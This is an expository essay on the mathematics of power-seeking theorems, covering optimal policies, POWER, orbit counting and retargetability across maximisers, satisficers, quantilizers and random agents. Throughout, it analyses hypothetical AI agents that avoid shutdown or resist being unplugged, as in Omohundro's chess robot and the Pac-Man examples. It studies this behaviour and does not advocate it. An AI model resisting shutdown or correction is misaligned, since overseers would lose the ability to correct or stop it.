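# Do power-seeking theorems about optimal agents extend to heuristic and short-sighted policies?

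## What the theorems prove about optimal agents

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about optimal agents, meaning agents that never miss a better way to pursue their goal. The best-known ones come from Alexander Turner and his co-authors. Roughly, they show that in many environments, most goals make it optimal for an agent to stay switched on and keep its options open. This matters to the debate about AI risk because such an agent would have a reason to resist people who want to correct it or turn it off. Real AI systems often miss better courses of action, so how far the theorems apply to them depends on exactly what the theorems establish and how much of the proof needs a perfect agent.

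The idea is about a decade older than the proofs. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", or "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he used the example of a chess-playing robot. An unplugged robot wins no more games, so it would rate almost any action that lets people unplug it as bad. It would also try to get space, time, energy and matter, because they help with almost any goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, restated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis: some intermediate aims raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. On his account, even an agent that places no value on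 its own survival has reason to survive if its goal extends into the future and it could help achieve that goal by still being around. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge, whereas people file tax returns because doing so serves many purposes, without feeling any urge to file them.

Neither author said how wide the range of goals is or how to count goals. Sceptics suspected that the whole worry came from treating machines as if they were people. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) stated the claim in a form that can be proved or refuted.

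### Markov decision processes and optimal policies

The theorems apply to Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step choice in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards). The model has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of landing in each state after taking a given action in the current one. At each step, the agent also receives a reward, which is a single number. What happens next depends only on the current state and action.

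*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, uses the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The robot has two states, battery high and battery low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, return to base and recharge. Searching on a high battery may leave it high or run it down to low. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery dies and it has to be rescued.

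*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions, such as "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low." A policy's value is the total reward expected from following it, with later rewards reduced by a discount rate γ, a number from 0 to 1. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ to the power t, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

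At least one optimal policy always exists, but which policy it is depends on the discount rate, as *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out. In the can robot example, suppose that searching on a high battery brings two cans per step and leaves the battery high four times out of five, that waiting brings half a can, and that searching on a low battery nearly always ends in a rescue. With a discount rate above about 0.26, the optimal policy recharges when the battery runs low. Below that, it waits instead, because later cans are too heavily discounted to make up for the step back to base, which earns nothing.

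### POWER in a small environment

Turner and colleagues' running example is a deterministic environment with eight states. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosopher's critical review of the theorems, describes it as two rooms, left and right, plus an off state. From the starting state, the agent can enter either room or shut down, and it can never come back. Each room has an entrance and two further states, and the agent can move back and forth between those two. In the right room it can also stay in either of them. In the left room it can stay in only one, and must leave the other on the next step. The shutdown state leads only to itself.

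The example leaves the rewards open, since the question is what happens across many possible reward functions (a reward function assigns a reward to every state). To compare states, the authors define a quantity they write in capitals, POWER:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the value of the best policy starting from state s, R(s) is the reward of s, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. So POWER measures how well an agent could do from a state, averaged over many goals it might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't control that. The factor in front keeps POWER on the same scale as a single reward. Without it, totals would grow without limit as γ approaches 1, since a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ).

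Now let each state's reward be an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. At the shutdown state the agent collects the same reward r forever. The subtraction and rescaling leave r, which averages 1/2, so the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2. From either of the two lasting states in the right room, the agent can stay or move to the other and stay there, so it ends up with the larger of two independent draws. The larger draw falls below x with probability x², so its average, and therefore the state's POWER, is 2/3. With n lasting options, the POWER would be n/(n + 1), so each further option adds less than the one before.

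The left room is in between. Its lasting state has a POWER of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 towards 7/12 as γ rises from 0 to 1. The neighbouring state is worth less here because the agent can be in it only every other step.

An action is power-seeking here when it leads to states with more POWER than the alternative does. The definition does not mention other people or control over them. An agent that walks into the right room instead of shutting down is seeking POWER only in this sense.

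### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions being averaged over. If all the reward is on the shutdown state, that state has the most POWER. A general claim therefore has to hold across distributions, and the proofs establish this by shuffling rewards among states.

Take any reward function and reassign its values among the states in every possible way. The resulting collection is its orbit. Thorstad gives a worked case in the eight-state environment. Let shutdown be worth 3, the two inner states of the left room 2 each, the two inner states of the right room 1 each, and everything else 0. The best policy shuts down. Swap the 3 with one of the 1s and it becomes best to go right. Swap the 3 with the 2 on the left room's lasting state instead, and it becomes best to go left. (Both changes need an agent that gives the future a fair amount of weight;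 any discount rate above 2/3 will do.)

"Most" has an exact meaning here. One action tends to be optimal over another when, in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first as favour the second. For example, one orbit has eight members, each with a reward of 1 on one state and 0 on the other seven. If γ is strictly between 0 and 1, shutdown is the unique best choice for one member, going left is best for three, and going right is best for three. The last member has its reward on the starting state, which makes all three choices equal. Going right therefore beats shutdown by three to one and ties with going left, which the definition allows. Other orbits break this tie. If the left room's pass-through state and its counterpart in the right room each have a reward of 1, only an agent on the right can keep collecting reward at every step.

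The core of the theory is a short proof that, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour going right as favour going left. The proof swaps each left-room state with its counterpart on the right. If a reward function makes going left strictly better, the swap turns it into one that makes going right strictly better, because the agent can now earn on the right everything it could earn on the left, while the left offers no more than the right did before. Two different left-favouring functions never turn into the same right-favouring one, so each left-favouring member of an orbit has its own right-favouring partner.

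This works only if the set of options on the right contains a relabelled copy of the set on the left. Formally, an option is a list of how often a policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. Multiplying each entry by that state's reward and adding the results gives the policy's value. The larger set contains a copy of the smaller one if we can swap some states in pairs, leave the rest alone, and thereby turn every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger.

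A tendency in this sense is a count over reward functions. It becomes a statement about probability in one special case, when every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Shuffling rewards among the states then leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so its orbit has only one member, and the favoured action is at least as likely to be optimal as the other. Otherwise, the count gives every member of an orbit equal weight, although the authors acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members than others.

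### Keeping options open, and avoiding shutdown

Turner and colleagues' Proposition 6.9 compares two actions available in the same state, where the options after the first action contain a copy of the options after the second. The first action tends to be power-seeking if the agent cannot return to the original state after taking the second. It tends to be optimal if the agent can reach the states that follow the two actions only by taking one of them. Both results hold at every discount rate from 0 to 1. If the first action leads to an extra option that is uniquely best for some reward function, the tendency does not also hold with the actions swapped, at least for rates strictly between 0 and 1. At 0 the advantage can vanish, because only the next state's reward counts.

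On AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Turner gave the example of someone who needs groceries and can phone a friend either to ask for a lift or to say "I hate you". After the insult, the caller can still do everything else but has lost the options that the friend's car made possible. The remaining options are a copy of part of the original set, so asking politely tends to be optimal. Turner and his coauthors suggest that a robot crossing a room will likewise tend not to smash a vase straight away.

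Proposition 6.9 requires an exact match. The copy must preserve every option, visit by visit, so one mismatched corridor can break the match. The paper describes these symmetries as hard to satisfy. Theorem 6.13 avoids much of the difficulty by considering only agents that maximise average reward per step, which is the limiting case as γ approaches 1. All that matters for such an agent is its long-run pattern, meaning the share of time it spends in each state once it has settled down. Suppose one set of long-run patterns contains a copy of another, and neither shares any states with the remaining patterns worth considering. Then policies that maximise average reward tend to end up in the larger set, however much the routes there differ.

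Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state in which the agent could stay forever. If there is at least one other such state, optimal policies tend to end up in one of the other long-run patterns instead. The guarantee is only "at least as many", but the margin can be very large. For example, if shutdown is one of 1,000 states in which an agent could stay forever, and their rewards are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, shutdown has the highest reward one time in a thousand.

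The corollary concerns where agents end up, so getting from there to shutdown-avoidance takes one more step. A robot that doesn't stay in the middle of the room forever may still pause there for a while. But an agent can't leave a terminal shutdown state, so if average-reward maximisers tend to end up elsewhere, they must tend never to enter it. The paper's main example is Pac-Man, the arcade game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. Suppose we keep the rules of movement but replace the usual score with another reward function. For most such functions, the best average-reward policy still avoids walking into the nearest ghost, because that leads to one final screen, while staying alive leads to thousands of possible long-run patterns.

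The result depends heavily on that last clause. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised the case where the game shows the same "game over" screen however the player dies. Turner agreed that average-reward maximisers would then have no particular tendency to stay alive, and that they would be a poor model of a smart player. One would have to look instead at agents that care a great deal about the future but are not indifferent to everything before the very end. The theorem therefore applies if the modeller represents shutdown as one absorbing state among many lasting ones, but not if every path finishes in the same state.

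### Where POWER and optimality come apart

Defining power as what helps with most goals does not guarantee that most goals favour seeking it. In the paper's counterexample, an agent can go north or north-east. North leads to a state from which it can reach every lasting option that north-east offers, plus one more. With uniform rewards and γ at its limit of 1, the state to the north has a POWER of 3/4 (the expected best of three draws) and the one to the north-east has 2/3. Yet going north is optimal with probability only 1/3, because it is a detour to the shared options and so is optimal only when the extra option is the best of the three.

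On AXRP, Turner illustrated the same point with a teleporter that can reach anywhere on Earth except one spot. Spending a moment on an upgrade would add that spot and so increase POWER, but it would waste time for most people, who want to go somewhere else. Such cases don't arise at a fork in the road, where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. There, the action that tends to be optimal for an average-reward maximiser also tends to seek POWER. Turner and colleagues think forks are reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions, and shutdown is the obvious example.

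### What the proofs leave out

The theorems cover optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. Turner and his coauthors acknowledge that in most real tasks the agent can't observe everything, and that learned policies, even superhuman ones, are rarely optimal. They expected their main conclusions to generalise but did not prove it. They also conjectured that, with γ close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. This conjecture goes well beyond the proofs, which include no other agents. Turner told AXRP that the paper by itself should not shift anyone's view of real-world risk very much.

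An agent that sees the whole state has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, but one that sees only part of it generally needs to remember past observations to act optimally. The theorems also restrict the form of the goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that theorems of this family assume an agent that maximises, or has been trained to maximise, a discounted sum of separate rewards. He relaxes this assumption by using decision trees and arbitrary preferences over final outcomes, but his agents are still perfect maximisers.

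Thorstad observes that Bostrom's thesis combines the claim that certain means would help with many goals with the claim that agents are likely to pursue those means. For an optimal agent, the second claim follows from the first by definition, because if one action is strictly best, the agent takes it. The second claim needs a separate argument for any other agent.

Which of two states has more POWER can depend on whether the agent is optimal. We wouldn't normally say that a person has the power to win the lottery, though some policy does pick the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues build a similar environment with 10^(10^10) actions. On the left, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right there are three final states, but two of them can each be reached only by a single action that an agent is unlikely ever to find by trial and error. By the original definition,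 the right has more POWER. For an agent that cannot find the two hidden actions, the left is better, because it can reach two final states there and only one on the right. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent averages 1/2 from the start if it acts at random, 3/4 if it knows everything except the hidden actions, and 5/6 if it knows everything.

An agent can fall short of optimal in several ways, which do not all threaten the theorems equally. Suppose the can robot is in an office where recharging on a low battery is the best thing to do. A nearly optimal robot usually recharges but occasionally slips, or settles for a policy almost as good as the best. A robot bounded in search compares options properly but considers only some of them, and may miss recharging. A short-sighted robot, in the extreme case, considers every action but weighs only the very next reward, so it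 waits for half a can. A rule-following robot heads for base when a red light comes on, without comparing options. "Trained" describes how a policy was produced, so a policy that comes from a learning process may turn out to be nearly optimal, short-sighted, a bundle of rules or some mixture. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theorems to a wide range of such decision-makers, requiring only that a change of parameter can redirect their choices, a property he calls retargetability.

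## How retargetability replaces optimality in the proof

In the eight-state example, the proof that most reward functions favour going right depended on one fact about the agent, that swapping rewards between the two rooms switches its choice from left to right. It did not depend on how the agent finds its best policy. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, keep the fact about swapping and drop the assumption that the agent is optimal.

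### Counting Pac-Man's endings

They cut the Pac-Man example down to three possible endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost eats him at once. If he goes right, he survives for a while and can end the game with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the agent that controls him assigns each ending a utility, meaning a number for how much the ending is worth to it, and picks the ending with the highest one. Let the three numbers be 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign them, and together they form one orbit:

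| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Ending with the highest utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

Two assignments send Pac-Man to the ghost and four keep him alive. The table shows this directly, but the proof needs a method that also works when the table is too big to write down. In the first row, swapping the utilities of the ghost and the cherry gives 5, 10, 0, and swapping those of the ghost and the apple gives 0, 5, 10. The same two swaps turn the second row into 0, 10, 5 and 5, 0, 10. Pac-Man survives in all four resulting rows, so each fatal row has two survival rows that it doesn't share with the other.

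### What counts as retargetable

Turner and Tadepalli call the smaller set of outcomes A (here, the ghost) and the larger one B (the two fruits). They write p(A | θ) for the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in A when its parameter is θ. For the agent above, θ is a utility function, but it can be anything that permutations act on. In one of their examples, a rule takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man to the ghost if the number is 1 and to the fruit otherwise. The number isn't a goal in any ordinary sense, but swapping 1 with another number still changes what happens to Pac-Man.

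In the basic version, Definition 3.3, a decision rule is simply retargetable from A to B if a single permutation φ makes p(A | φ·θ) less than p(B | φ·θ) for every parameter θ where p(A | θ) is greater than p(B | θ). Any such rule favours B over A for at least as many members of every orbit as it favours A over B, which is the same sense of "most" as in the theorems about optimal agents.

For the utility maximiser, swapping ghost and cherry is enough to turn the fatal rows into survival rows. No permutation works in the other direction, because it would have to turn four different survival rows into four different fatal ones, and the orbit has only two.

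Definition 3.5 is the stronger version, and it uses n permutations, φ₁ to φₙ. The choice of permutations may vary from orbit to orbit. A rule is n-fold retargetable from A to B if the following conditions hold for every parameter θ that favours A:

1. Each permutation redirects the choice: p(A | φᵢ·θ) is less than p(B | φᵢ·θ).
2. Each φᵢ·θ is itself a permitted parameter.
3. Two different permutations never lead to the same parameter, even if they start from different ones.

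The second condition matters when some parameters are ruled out. Suppose the designers will always give the ghost a utility of 10. Only the first two rows of the table remain, and Pac-Man dies in both. Any swap that would save him leads to a row the designers would never choose, so the tendency to survive disappears even though the agent still maximises utility.

To show why the third condition is needed, Turner and Tadepalli construct a rule that breaks it. The rule takes the numbers 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Three of the six orders lead Pac-Man to the ghost and three lead him to the fruit, and swapping any two numbers turns an order from one group into an order from the other. Each of the two usual swaps therefore turns all three ghost orders into fruit orders. Together the swaps produce each of the three fruit orders twice, so counting the six results as distinct would wrongly suggest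 that fruit orders outnumber ghost orders two to one.

### The theorem and its proof

By Theorem 3.6, if a decision rule is n-fold retargetable from A to B, then in every orbit at least n times as many parameters favour B as favour A.

The proof works by counting. Suppose *a* of the parameters in an orbit favour A. Applying φ₁ to each of them gives *a* distinct parameters, because a permutation can be undone and so never sends two parameters to the same one. By the first condition these all favour B, and by the second they are all permitted. Doing the same with φ₂ through φₙ gives *n* batches of *a* parameters in total, and by the third condition no parameter is in two batches. At least *n* × *a* parameters in the orbit therefore favour B.

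This argument contains no states, actions or discount rate, and no agent that compares options. According to a footnote in the paper, the results don't require A and B to be sets of outcomes either, so any two labels work. The rule with the whole numbers, for instance, is five-fold retargetable from the ghost to the fruit, because 1 can change places with any of the other five numbers. If we reversed the rule so that Pac-Man survived only on a 1, the theorem would establish a five-to-one tendency to die.

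Theorem 3.6 does not itself involve power. Separate results connect it to power by showing that many natural ways of choosing are retargetable towards whichever set of options is larger. In Pac-Man, the larger set is available only to a player who stays alive, which is why Turner and Tadepalli describe moving towards it as power-seeking.

The theorem also helps Turner and Tadepalli prove a conjecture from the work on optimal policies. Turner and colleagues had proved only that "at least as many" reward functions favour the larger set, but they conjectured that if going right leads to 500 times as many options, it is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions. In the earlier example, shutdown is one of 1,000 states where an agent could stay forever. Shutdown can swap rewards with any of the other 999, so for agents that maximise average reward, at least 999 times as many members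 of every orbit favour one of the other states. This result does not require the rewards to be independent draws from the same distribution, as the earlier figure of one in a thousand did.

### How large the majority is

Ties matter when we convert "n times as many" into a percentage. Suppose that in some orbit a parameters favour A, b favour B and t favour neither. By the theorem, b is at least n × a, so the whole orbit, a + b + t, has at least (n + 1) × a members. The parameters that favour A therefore make up at most 1/(n + 1) of the orbit. The rest make up at least n/(n + 1), or two-thirds when n is 2, but they include the ties, so the share that favours B can be smaller than that.

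Even a maximiser can produce many ties. Suppose the utilities are 10, 10 and 0. The orbit has three members, since exchanging the two 10s changes nothing. In one of them both fruits are worth 10, and Pac-Man survives. In the other two, the ghost ties with one of the fruits, and a maximiser that breaks ties with a coin toss is as likely to die as to survive. Survival is therefore strictly favoured in only a third of the orbit. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, restate the theorem and apply it to shutdown. They give n/(n + 1) as the share of goals for which the agent will avoid being shut down, but the theorem yields that figure for the goals that make avoiding shutdown at least as likely as shutting down.

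An extreme case is an agent that ignores its parameter and chooses left or right by tossing a coin. No parameter favours the ghost, so there is nothing to redirect, and the agent satisfies the definition for every n. No parameter favours survival either, so the agent also satisfies the definition in the other direction. The share of parameters that favour survival or tie is 100 per cent, even though Pac-Man dies half the time.

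The count also doesn't measure how strongly each parameter favours one side. Suppose we change the whole-number rule so that a 1 still means certain death, but each of the other five numbers gives Pac-Man only a 51 per cent chance of survival. The rule is still five-fold retargetable, and five parameters out of six still favour survival. But if we pick the number by rolling a die, Pac-Man dies about 57 per cent of the time.

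These tendencies also aren't always transitive. Suppose a rule has three settings, under which the chance of choosing the ghost is 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, the cherry 3/6, 1/6 and 2/6, and the apple 2/6, 3/6 and 1/6. The ghost is likelier than the cherry under two of the three settings, the cherry is likelier than the apple under two, and the apple is likelier than the ghost under two. The same kind of cycle can occur in elections with three candidates. Turner and Tadepalli prove only a limited form of transitivity, so "tends to choose B over A" doesn't behave like an ordinary preference. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on AI systems and human override, describes the results as tendencies "across goal-space, not facts about any fixed agent".

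### When one set of options contains copies of another

To apply the theorem to a realistic decision rule, we need to establish retargetability without trying every parameter. Turner and Tadepalli do this by comparing the options. They treat each option as an outcome lottery, a probability distribution over outcomes that the agent can bring about. For example, one lottery gives the ghost for certain, and another gives a 30 per cent chance of the cherry and a 70 per cent chance of the apple. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

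B contains n copies of A if there are n ways of swapping outcomes that each turn A into some part of B and leave the copies made by the other swaps unchanged. Each swap must also leave the full set of options unchanged. In Pac-Man, swapping the ghost with the cherry turns {ghost} into {cherry} and doesn't move the apple. Swapping the ghost with the apple turns {ghost} into {apple} and doesn't move the cherry, so the fruit set {cherry, apple} contains two copies of {ghost}.

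Having more options is not enough. Suppose that going right no longer lets Pac-Man pick a fruit, only a lottery that gives a 30 per cent chance of the cherry and a 70 per cent chance of the apple, or one with those odds reversed. There are still two options on the right and one on the left, but neither lottery is a relabelled version of the certain outcome on the left. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, a maximiser still survives in four of the six permutations. With 10, 9 and 0, it goes to the ghost in four of the six. When the ghost is worth 9, for example, the best option on the right is a 70 per cent chance of 10, which is worth 7.

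### Seven ways of choosing

Proposition A.11 covers seven decision rules, each of which produces the n-fold tendency whenever B contains n copies of A. Two are versions of maximising, one of which breaks ties at random. The other five are listed below.

A minimiser picks the option with the lowest expected utility. This is the same as maximising after multiplying every utility by −1, so the count can't change. Pac-Man now survives when the ghost is worth 10 or 5 and dies when it is worth 0.

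A Boltzmann-rational agent usually picks good options but sometimes picks worse ones. It chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(U/T), where U is the option's expected utility and T is a "temperature" that sets how random the choice is. The agent almost maximises expected utility when T is near zero, and picks every option with almost equal probability when T is very high.

A best-of-k agent draws k options at random, each equally likely on every draw, and takes the best. A satisficer picks at random among the options that are good enough, an idea Turner and Tadepalli trace to the economist Herbert Simon. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as a safer alternative to a maximiser, starts with a base distribution that gives each option a probability, ranks the options, and picks at random from the top fraction q of that distribution. The proof covers only a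 uniform base distribution, in which all options are equally likely.

The following table gives Pac-Man's chance of survival under these rules. Three columns are enough because each utility for the ghost occurs in two permutations, and swapping the two fruits doesn't change his chance. The first four rows are Turner and Tadepalli's figures, and the last two follow from their definitions.

| Decision rule | Ghost worth 10 | Ghost worth 5 | Ghost worth 0 | Permutations for survival / tied / for the ghost |
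|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 / 0 / 2 |
| Minimising | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 / 0 / 2 |
| Boltzmann, T = 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 4 / 0 / 2 |
| Satisficing, threshold 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 / 4 / 0 |
| Best of two draws | 0.444 | 0.667 | 0.889 | 4 / 0 / 2 |
| Quantilizing, top half | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1 | 4 / 0 / 2 |

In the caption to their figures, Turner and Tadepalli write that two-thirds of the permutations make survival strictly more likely under each of the four rules they tabulate, but the correct fraction for the satisficer is one-third. With a threshold of 3, the outcomes worth 10 and 5 are both good enough. In the two permutations where the ghost is worth 0, only the fruits qualify and Pac-Man always survives. In the other four, the ghost and one fruit qualify, and the agent picks between them with equal probability. The proposition still holds, because the number of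 permutations that favour survival (two) is at least twice the number that favour the ghost (zero).

A satisficer's behaviour depends on its threshold. If the threshold is above 5 and at most 10, only the best outcome qualifies and the agent acts as a maximiser. If it is 0 or below, every outcome qualifies, so Pac-Man survives two times out of three in all six permutations. If it is above 10, no outcome qualifies, and the formal definition gives both sets a probability of zero, which counts as another tie.

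Noise can have a similar effect. At a temperature of 1, the Boltzmann agent nearly always ends up with its favourite outcome, which is the ghost in two of the six permutations. At a temperature of 20, Pac-Man survives about 58 per cent of the time even in those two, because the two fruits together are more likely than the ghost. A noisier agent can therefore favour survival in all six permutations, although its survival is less certain in the other four than it was before.

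Averaged over the six permutations, Pac-Man survives exactly two-thirds of the time under every rule in the table, including the satisficer. The rules distinguish the three endings only by their utilities, so each ending comes up a third of the time over the whole orbit. The rules differ in how survival is spread across the permutations. The maximiser always survives in some permutations and never in the others, while the satisficer is certain to survive in two and has an even chance in the other four.

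For every rule except quantilizing, the proposition also applies to probability distributions over utility functions, which is useful when it is uncertain which utility function a designer will choose. An orbit then consists of distributions instead of single utility functions. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the result for quantilizers extends in the same way.

### Rules that look only at expected utility

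Most of these cases follow from the more general Theorem A.13, which covers any rule that chooses each option with a probability that depends only on the options' expected utilities and the number of options. If B contains n copies of A, and the swaps leave the menu unchanged, then in each orbit, every such rule favours B over A for at least n times as many members as it favours A over B.

This is because such a rule distinguishes outcomes only by their utilities. Suppose that for some utility function, the ghost has a probability of 0.6, the cherry 0.3 and the apple 0.1, so death is more likely than survival. Swapping the utilities of the ghost and the cherry leaves the list of expected utilities unchanged, so the cherry's probability becomes 0.6 and the ghost's 0.3. Survival rises from 0.4 to 0.7. Swapping the ghost with the apple instead leaves the ghost with 0.1 and raises survival to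 0.9. The two swaps produce different utility functions, because the cherry has more than half of the probability under one and the apple does under the other. All three conditions of Definition 3.5 hold, with n = 2.

This reasoning does not assume that higher utility makes an option more likely to be chosen. An agent that picks the outcome whose utility is closest to 6, for example, will always pick the outcome worth 5 when the utilities are 10, 5 and 0. That outcome is the ghost in two of the six permutations and a fruit in the other four. An agent that tosses a coin each time to decide whether to satisfice or choose like a Boltzmann agent has the same tendency, because its choice probabilities also depend only on expected utilities. Making an agent less ambitious, or even perverse, therefore does not remove the result as long as expected utilities alone guide its choice.

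An agent can escape the theorem if its choices depend on something other than the parameter. The simplest case is the rule that Turner and Tadepalli call "stubborn", which sends Pac-Man to the ghost whatever the parameter is. The rule picks the ghost under all six permutations of the parameter, and since no swap changes the outcome, it is not retargetable. A rule that always picks the cherry also ignores its parameter, yet it satisfies the definition, because the definition only concerns parameters under which the rule picks the ghost, and there are none. Formal retargetability therefore rules out a fixed preference for the smaller set, but it does not mean that an agent can be steered towards anything we like.

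Partly biased agents fall between the maximiser and the stubborn rule. Suppose an agent maximises utility but adds a fixed bonus to the ghost's utility, whether that is 10, 5 or 0. With a bonus of 3, its choices don't change, because a ghost worth 5 counts for only 8 and still loses to the fruit worth 10. With a bonus of 6, that ghost counts for 11, and the agent dies in four of the six permutations. With a bonus above 10, it always dies. Theorem A.13 does not apply because the bonus stays with the ghost when we permute the utilities.

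With any positive bonus, however small, the tendency no longer holds for every orbit, because some utility functions have even smaller differences between outcomes. With utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, a bonus of 3 sends Pac-Man to the ghost every time. The original count still holds for goals whose utilities are far apart compared with the bonus. How much a built-in bias matters therefore depends on which goals the agent might have and how much their utilities differ between the options.

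### Choosing an outcome at random

The result extends even to an agent that has no goal. Turner introduces this case in his dissertation with a dialogue between Alice and Bob about three playing cards, one in box A and two in box B. Alice thinks that most parameters should lead an agent to take a card from box B. Bob replies that the agent could ignore its parameter and take the card from box A on a whim. Alice accepts this, but points out that an agent that picks a card at random also ignores its parameter, and is still twice as likely to pick from box B.

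In Pac-Man, an agent that picks one of the three endings at random survives with probability 2/3 under every parameter, without valuing survival, comparing endings or knowing their utilities. If the utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, POWER is 2/3 on the right and 1/2 on the left, as it was for the right room and shutdown. The random agent can't use that advantage and gets 1/2 on average on both sides. It still goes right two times out of three because two of the three endings are there.

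In the original argument for instrumental convergence, an agent seeks power because it has a reason to. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, resists being unplugged because it would win fewer games. The new proof doesn't need the agent to reason this way, and it applies just as well to an agent that tries to do as badly as possible. This makes the result much broader, but it also means we can't infer that an agent wants power, or has worked out what power is good for, from its belonging to a class that "tends to seek power" in this sense.

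Turner and Tadepalli also apply the idea to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure in a temple full of traps. An outcome is whatever the agent observes on the screen after 1,000 steps. One of their agents picks a reachable screen at random and then follows a policy that produces it. Far more screens are reachable if the player leaves the first room, because the player can be in more places and carry more combinations of items. The agent therefore tends to leave the room under every parameter.

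For an agent that maximises the reward of the final screen, they show that n is at least the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down. If 20,100 screens required leaving and 200 didn't, n would be at least 100, and at most one in 101 of the reward functions in any orbit would favour staying.

An agent that ends up at a randomly chosen screen has to climb the ladders and avoid the traps on the way, which is quite difficult. It is like a driver who picks a destination at random and then drives there, which Turner and Tadepalli contrast with turning the steering wheel at random. Their proof doesn't require the agent to choose an outcome intelligently, because their model assumes that the agent can bring about whichever outcome it chooses.

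## Agents that are nearly optimal or search only part of their options

Under every rule in the Pac-Man table, the agent distinguishes the three endings only by their utilities. A nearly optimal agent may also use other criteria. It must choose an option whose utility is close to the highest available, but the definition doesn't specify how it chooses among the options that qualify. For example, it could shut down whenever doing so loses little utility.

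### How much slack the tendency tolerates

If the utility of each outcome is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, we can calculate how likely an agent with random goals is to make a given choice. Tarsney points this out but leaves the calculations to future research. The calculation for the simplest case with an inexact agent takes only a few lines, though neither his paper nor Turner and Tadepalli's includes it.

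Suppose an agent faces one fatal outcome and n survivable ones, and we know only that its choice is worth at most ε less than the best available outcome. In Pac-Man, the ghost is fatal and the two fruits are survivable, so n is 2. If the ghost is worth 0.5, the better fruit 0.55 and ε is 0.1, the agent may go to the ghost, whereas a maximiser would not. The agent is guaranteed to survive only if the best survivable outcome is worth over ε more than the fatal one.

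Call the utility of the best survivable outcome m. The fatal outcome is worth less than m − ε with probability m − ε, or 0 if m is below ε. The best of n uniform draws has density n × m^(n−1), so averaging over m gives

P(must survive) = ∫ from ε to 1 of (m − ε) × n × m^(n−1) dm = (1 − ε) − (1 − ε^(n+1)) / (n + 1)

At ε = 0, this probability is n/(n + 1), the same as for a maximiser. By a similar calculation, the probability that the agent has to die, because the fatal outcome beats all the others by more than ε, is (1 − ε)^(n+1) / (n + 1). For the remaining goals, the agent may either die or survive.

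| Survivable outcomes | ε | Must survive | Must die | May do either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.567 | 0.243 | 0.190 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.469 | 0.171 | 0.360 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.800 | 0.035 | 0.165 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.011 | 0.289 |

The guaranteed majority disappears when ε reaches about 0.17 with two survivable outcomes and about 0.4 with nine. The threshold rises because the best of nine draws is worth 0.9 on average, against 0.67 for the best of two, so the fatal outcome's value comes close to the best less often.

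While ε is small, each extra 0.01 of slack lowers the guarantee by about one percentage point, almost regardless of n. With millions of survivable outcomes, the best is worth almost 1, but the fatal outcome still has a probability of about ε of coming within ε of it. So once ε reaches half of the utility scale, no number of options can guarantee a majority.

Even if survival is not guaranteed for most goals, an agent may still survive for most of them. With two fruits and ε at 0.2, the result for 36 per cent of goals depends on which outcome within ε of the best the agent picks. If it picks among them at random, it treats the endings alike and survives two-thirds of the time, whatever ε is.

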